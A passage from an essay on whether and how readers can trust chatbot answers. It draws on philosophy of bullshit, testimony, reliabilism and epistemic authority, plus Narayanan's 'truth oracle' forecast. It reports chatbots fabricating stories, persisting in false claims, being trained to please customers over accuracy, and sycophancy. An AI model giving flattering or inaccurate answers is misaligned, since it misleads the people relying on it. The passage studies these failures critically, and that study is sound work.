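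Other critics think the word "bullshit" doesn't apply to chatbots at all. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept requires an agent. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, argues that it requires an ulterior motive, since an actor rehearsing a part doesn't care whether the lines are true but isn't bullshitting. He compares a chatbot to a compass, which responds to the Earth's magnetic field and so helps people find geographic north.

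Hicks and colleagues could accept the comparison, because a compass has no concern for north. But that is no reason to distrust the compass, so a chatbot's lack of concern for truth can't be a sufficient reason to distrust the chatbot. Navigators do, however, have charts showing how far a compass needle points from true north in different places, and they don't rely on the needle at all near the magnetic poles. Chatbot users have no comparable guide to the errors in what they read.

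DeVilling avoids the problem of the missing speaker by applying the term "bullshit without bullshitter" to any process that rewards statements for seeming convincing, whether or not they are accurate. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant fits this definition because its training rewarded only customer satisfaction. Training against an answer key doesn't fit, so under this definition developers can reduce bullshit by changing what they reward.

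Another reply, published in the same journal as Hicks and colleagues' paper, defines bullshit by how an answer is produced rather than by the speaker's attitude. On this view, a program bullshits when it answers a factual question without assessing whether the answer is true. The reply describes asking ChatGPT in October 2023 about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. ChatGPT produced a detailed story about a garden party, with photographers present. In November, it answered the same question by saying there was no record of such an incident.

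By this definition, a chatbot stops bullshitting once it checks its answers against outside sources, even poor ones. It could copy a wrong date from a careless website and still not count as bullshitting. Wyatt's *Output first* proposes judging the quality of the output instead, so that the test becomes accuracy. Readers who keep to Frankfurt's idea have to find out whether anything in the chatbot's training, or in the checking of an answer, depended on the answer being true. They can't tell that from the answer itself, so they would need the company's documentation or an outside audit.

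### Testimony and someone to hold responsible

When a neighbour tells a driver that the coast road is closed, she gives her word, and the driver can blame her if she made it up. On one account of testimony, listeners are entitled to believe what a speaker tells them because the speaker has accepted responsibility for its truth.

Philosophers have mostly reserved testimony for people. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this: a witness must intend to tell someone something, be open to criticism as careless or irrational, and be capable of betraying trust. A computer meets none of these conditions. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg points out that when a computer gives a wrong result, people blame the programmer or their own use of it. Faria (2024), in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*, describes the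 orthodox view that a chatbot is at most an instrument, like a thermometer.

People have long considered a witness's character when judging testimony. Freiman cites the historian Steven Shapin, who found that seventeenth-century English science relied on the word of gentlemen. Because gentlemen had a secure income, people thought they had less reason to lie than merchants or labourers did, a standard that would have excluded companies that sell chatbots.

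But people do learn things from machines that speak. Freiman's example is a car's navigation system announcing that a road is closed. Elizabeth Fricker, who defends the orthodox view, calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony". She accepts, though, that a passenger who discovers the voice is automated still has the same basis for believing it. The passenger can rely on the railway company, which set up the system and has to deal with complaints.

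*AI Assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for a machine to make assertions of its own: its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Base models fail the first requirement because pretraining does not give their text this function. Training for correctness may supply it, but does not by itself make a model liable to sanctions. A person who keeps telling falsehoods loses friends or a job, and so has a reason to stop. A user's thumbs-down may affect a later version of the model, but does not penalize the current one.

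Butlin and Viebahn also consider "proxy assertions", which an AI system produces on behalf of a person or organisation. A Canadian case from 2024 shows how this can work. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to compensate him. By contrast, OpenAI warns customers not to rely on ChatGPT alone, so if a reader asks it when a bridge opened, no person or organisation vouches for the answer.

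*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that holding owners responsible for what chatbots say doesn't fit how conversations with chatbots work. A user who writes "You said 1932 a minute ago" is addressing the chatbot, and probably nobody at the company has ever thought about the claim. The paper concludes that we must either widen our idea of responsibility or accept that chatbots don't really speak. But the person who receives a complaint need not be the one responsible. A customer can argue with a shop assistant about a faulty kettle and get the refund from the shop.

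Several philosophers look for a middle position. *Chatting with Bots* classes chatbots as "proto-assertors", which do something short of full assertion. Freiman proposes a new category, "AI-testimony", for output that states something, is generated and delivered by a machine with no other person directly involved, and seems to its audience like something a human would produce. None of these conditions requires accuracy, so an invented birthday can meet them all, and calling an answer AI-testimony gives a reader no reason to believe it.

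A person can still vouch for text that a program wrote. In an interview with Dizikes (2026), *Q&A*, the MIT researcher Deb Roy argues that people need accountability and "answerability" in civic communication even when AI drafts the words. Under the testimony account, a reader therefore has to check who vouches for an answer, whether that person or organisation examined it, and what they would do if it proved false.

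The main difficulty with this account is that a person can take full responsibility for a statement and still be wrong. The neighbour may misremember which road is closed. The account's defenders can reply that people who expect blame take more care. That is often true, but responsibility is then valuable mainly as a sign of accuracy, which a reader might be able to measure directly.

### Reliable instruments

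According to the best-known early form of reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People who read a good thermometer have justified beliefs about the temperature, even though the thermometer has no intentions and vouches for nothing. If a chatbot's answers are usually right, people who believe them could also be justified, whatever goes on inside the model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take the opposite view, that Epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate.

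Some philosophers with very different views of machine speech also leave room for this approach. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* denies that a model's sentences mean anything, but grants that people can use them to gain true beliefs and even knowledge. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe and connects the study of such conversation with the study of scientific instruments. So readers may be able to learn from machine text even while it is unsettled whether that text is speech.

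The comparison with instruments has limits. A thermometer gives a number on a fixed scale, whereas a chatbot gives sentences on almost any subject. A thermometer's design also stays the same after it is made, while a company can change a chatbot overnight, and earlier measurements of its accuracy may then no longer hold. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) argues that neither the instrument category nor the testimony category is adequate by itself.

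In a 1990 thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants a very accurate thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head, along with a device that turns its readings into beliefs. Truetemp correctly thinks that it is 104°F, but he has no idea why he thinks so. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature. A person who believes a chatbot without any idea of how often it is right is in a similar position, even if the chatbot is very accurate.

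Reliabilists can insist that Truetemp does know, or they can require some evidence that the process is reliable. The second answer is more useful to readers, because they can get such evidence. A nurse doesn't need to understand how an electronic thermometer works if the hospital tests it regularly. Similarly, chatbot users would need independent test results for the version they are using.

Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that reliability is not enough for knowledge. In Hila's view, models lack "reflective" justification, the ability to give good reasons for a belief, and only "reliably transmit information whose reflective basis has been established in advance". For example, when a model gives the date a bridge opened, it passes on what someone once saw and wrote down. A model can produce reasons when asked, but a fluent reason may be as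 unfounded as the answer it supports.

An atlas can't justify its contents either, and Hila accepts that people may rely on reliable sources outside their own fields. The worry is that if all engineers took correct figures from a model without understanding them, fewer people would be able to notice a mistake or work out the next figure. Hila therefore argues that professionals have a duty to understand the basis for claims in their own field, and that people who lack that understanding should consistently assess how reliable their sources are.

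New mathematics is a counterexample to the claim that models only transmit what people have already established. OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 included proofs that nobody had found before. Such a proof contains its own justification, which a mathematician can follow and Lean can check. A reader who can examine the justification has little need to know whether the model "has" it. Most factual answers contain no such justification, because a reader cannot work out the year a bridge opened by reasoning alone.

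### Reliable on which questions?

A reliabilist also has to say which questions count when measuring how often a process is right. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it is closely related to the reference-class problem in probability theory. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 10,000 questions, of which 1,000 concern rare topics:

| Class of questions | Number | Right | Accuracy |
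|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
| Rare topics | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Rare topics, with an official page in the context | 250 | 230 | 92% |
| Rare topics, without such a page | 750 | 370 | 49% |

A reader asks when a small railway station closed, and the chatbot answers with a link to the railway's official records. That answer belongs to three of these classes, so its reliability is 95%, 60% or 92%, depending on which class is used. Without the link, the 92% would fall to 49%. All the figures are correct, and reliabilism alone doesn't establish which one determines whether the reader is justified in believing the answer.

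Always choosing the narrowest class doesn't work. That class contains only this question, put to this version of the model in these words. At a temperature near zero, the model gives the same answer every time, so its reliability is either 100% or 0%. Every true answer would then be justified and every false one unjustified, and even a lucky guess would count as the product of a reliable process.

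Hans Reichenbach, who studied the same problem in probability, recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible advice for chatbot users, since a narrow class fits their question better, but it usually contains fewer test results. If a test includes only 20 questions about closed railway stations and the chatbot gets 12 right, its measured accuracy is 60%, but its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. With 1,000 questions, the margin would shrink to about three points on either side.

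The reader must also be able to tell which class a question belongs to. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 in January 2026 why María Corina Machado had received the prize. ChatGPT persisted in a demonstrably false claim about these recent events. Machado's prize was only a few months old, and a recent event can be as hard as an obscure one for a model answering from memory. A reader might still expect accuracy close to 100%, because Nobel Prizes are among the best-documented subjects. Earp caught the mistake because he had just read about the prize in *The New York Times*.

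Even the overall figure depends on what people ask. In the invented test, the chatbot gets 98.9% of the common questions right, and only a tenth of the questions are about rare topics. If two-fifths of a local historian's questions are about rare topics, the same chatbot's accuracy for that historian is about 83%.

### Experts and authorities

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski adapts Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. On her account, another person's belief has authority for someone who conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by adopting it than by working the matter out themselves. The authority's belief then replaces their own reasons on that question rather than adding to them, which she calls "preemption".

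Replacing one's own reasons with an expert's judgment can make sense when the expert is more reliable. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and a patient about 60%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 42% of the questions, and the doctor is right in six out of seven of those cases. A patient who always follows the doctor is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a patient who sides with their own opinion in a randomly chosen half of the disagreements.

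Jennifer Lackey objects that people who set aside their own reasons can't protect themselves when an authority says something outrageous. If a doctor prescribes 500 tablets a day, the patient's common sense ought to count. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann reply that an authority's view replaces a person's own reasons about the question, but not their reasons to doubt the authority. An absurd dose is evidence that the doctor misread the chart. This defence works less well for chatbots, whose errors often look ordinary, such as giving the year 1932 as 1923.

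Zagzebski's test refers to what another person believes, and a language model may not believe anything. Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that this need not rule out machines, because authority does not have to work through intentional testimony. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a Virginia Tech thesis, groups Hauswald with Freiman among philosophers who revise existing concepts to suit AI or invent new ones. If "gives the answer" replaces "believes", as it did with Nozick's conditions, Zagzebski's test becomes a comparison of success rates, and a chatbot can pass it on some subjects.

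Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems are not experts, however accurate their predictions, because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. In their view, a person who has learned to use such a system well can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. For example, a radiologist working with an image-reading program might qualify, though the program alone would not.

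Understanding matters to readers partly because experts who have it can handle unusual cases and notice when a question rests on a mistake. But researchers can test a program on such cases too. If it did as well as the radiologist on all of them, a patient choosing between their diagnoses would have little reason to prefer the radiologist's. Adding a person to the program doesn't guarantee a better result either. In the experiments on reliance, people accepted many wrong answers and rejected many right ones, so the person and program together would need their own track record.

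Sycophancy is a more practical obstacle, because an authority's view can replace a reader's reasons only if it doesn't simply repeat them. Readers can reduce sycophancy by asking without revealing which answer they prefer.

Readers also have to make Zagzebski's comparison separately for each subject. Human experts usually have a recognised field, and a heart specialist will send a patient with a rash to someone else. A chatbot answers questions about hearts, rashes and railway stations in the same style. The comparison is with what readers could find out for themselves with reasonable effort, which includes opening an official web page. A chatbot that beats their unaided guesses may still do worse than such a search.

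### A default source of facts

Readers may start treating chatbots as authorities without doing any of these checks. *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a ‘truth oracle’* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a talk that Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, gave to journalists in autumn 2026. He said that chatbots could become the default source of factual answers within a decade. He thinks "virtually all" straightforward factual questions, such as who is running for office, are moving to chatbots. A Pew survey found that 10% of Americans already use chatbots as a "truth oracle".

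Narayanan expects common errors to become rarer as companies connect models to web search, documents and data analysis. He thinks his young children may never encounter hallucinations as adults do now. He compares the change to Wikipedia, which people once distrusted and many now consider authoritative. But he doesn't think this outcome is inevitable or necessarily desirable. He expects journalists to continue handling contested questions, where they can state their own perspective openly.

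The forecast is plausible for facts that are well documented and easy to look up, and the large gains on AA-Omniscience support it. The comparison with Wikipedia is less reassuring, because anyone can see who changed a Wikipedia article and correct a mistake for every later reader. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, usually in a private conversation, so a user who finds an error has no public page to correct.

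Narayanan's own example also shows how much a default source can depend on whatever it happens to find. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) discusses a *Washington Post* investigation of an obscure one-person website that had become a key source for chatbots' answers about the 2026 elections. The owner meant no harm, and the site happened to be easy for language models to use. Some of its errors appeared in chatbots' answers. After the *Post* raised the issue, ChatGPT cited the site much less, but Anthropic's citations of it increased.

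A chatbot's future reliability also depends on people continuing to produce accurate sources. Narayanan warns that licensing deals may pay publishers less than their journalism is worth, because publishers need chatbots to reach readers more than an AI company needs any one publisher. If local newspapers close as a result, chatbots will have fewer reports to retrieve about who is standing for the town council. Readers who had come to trust chatbots on such questions would have no obvious sign that the answers drew on fewer sources, and they would have fewer places to check them.
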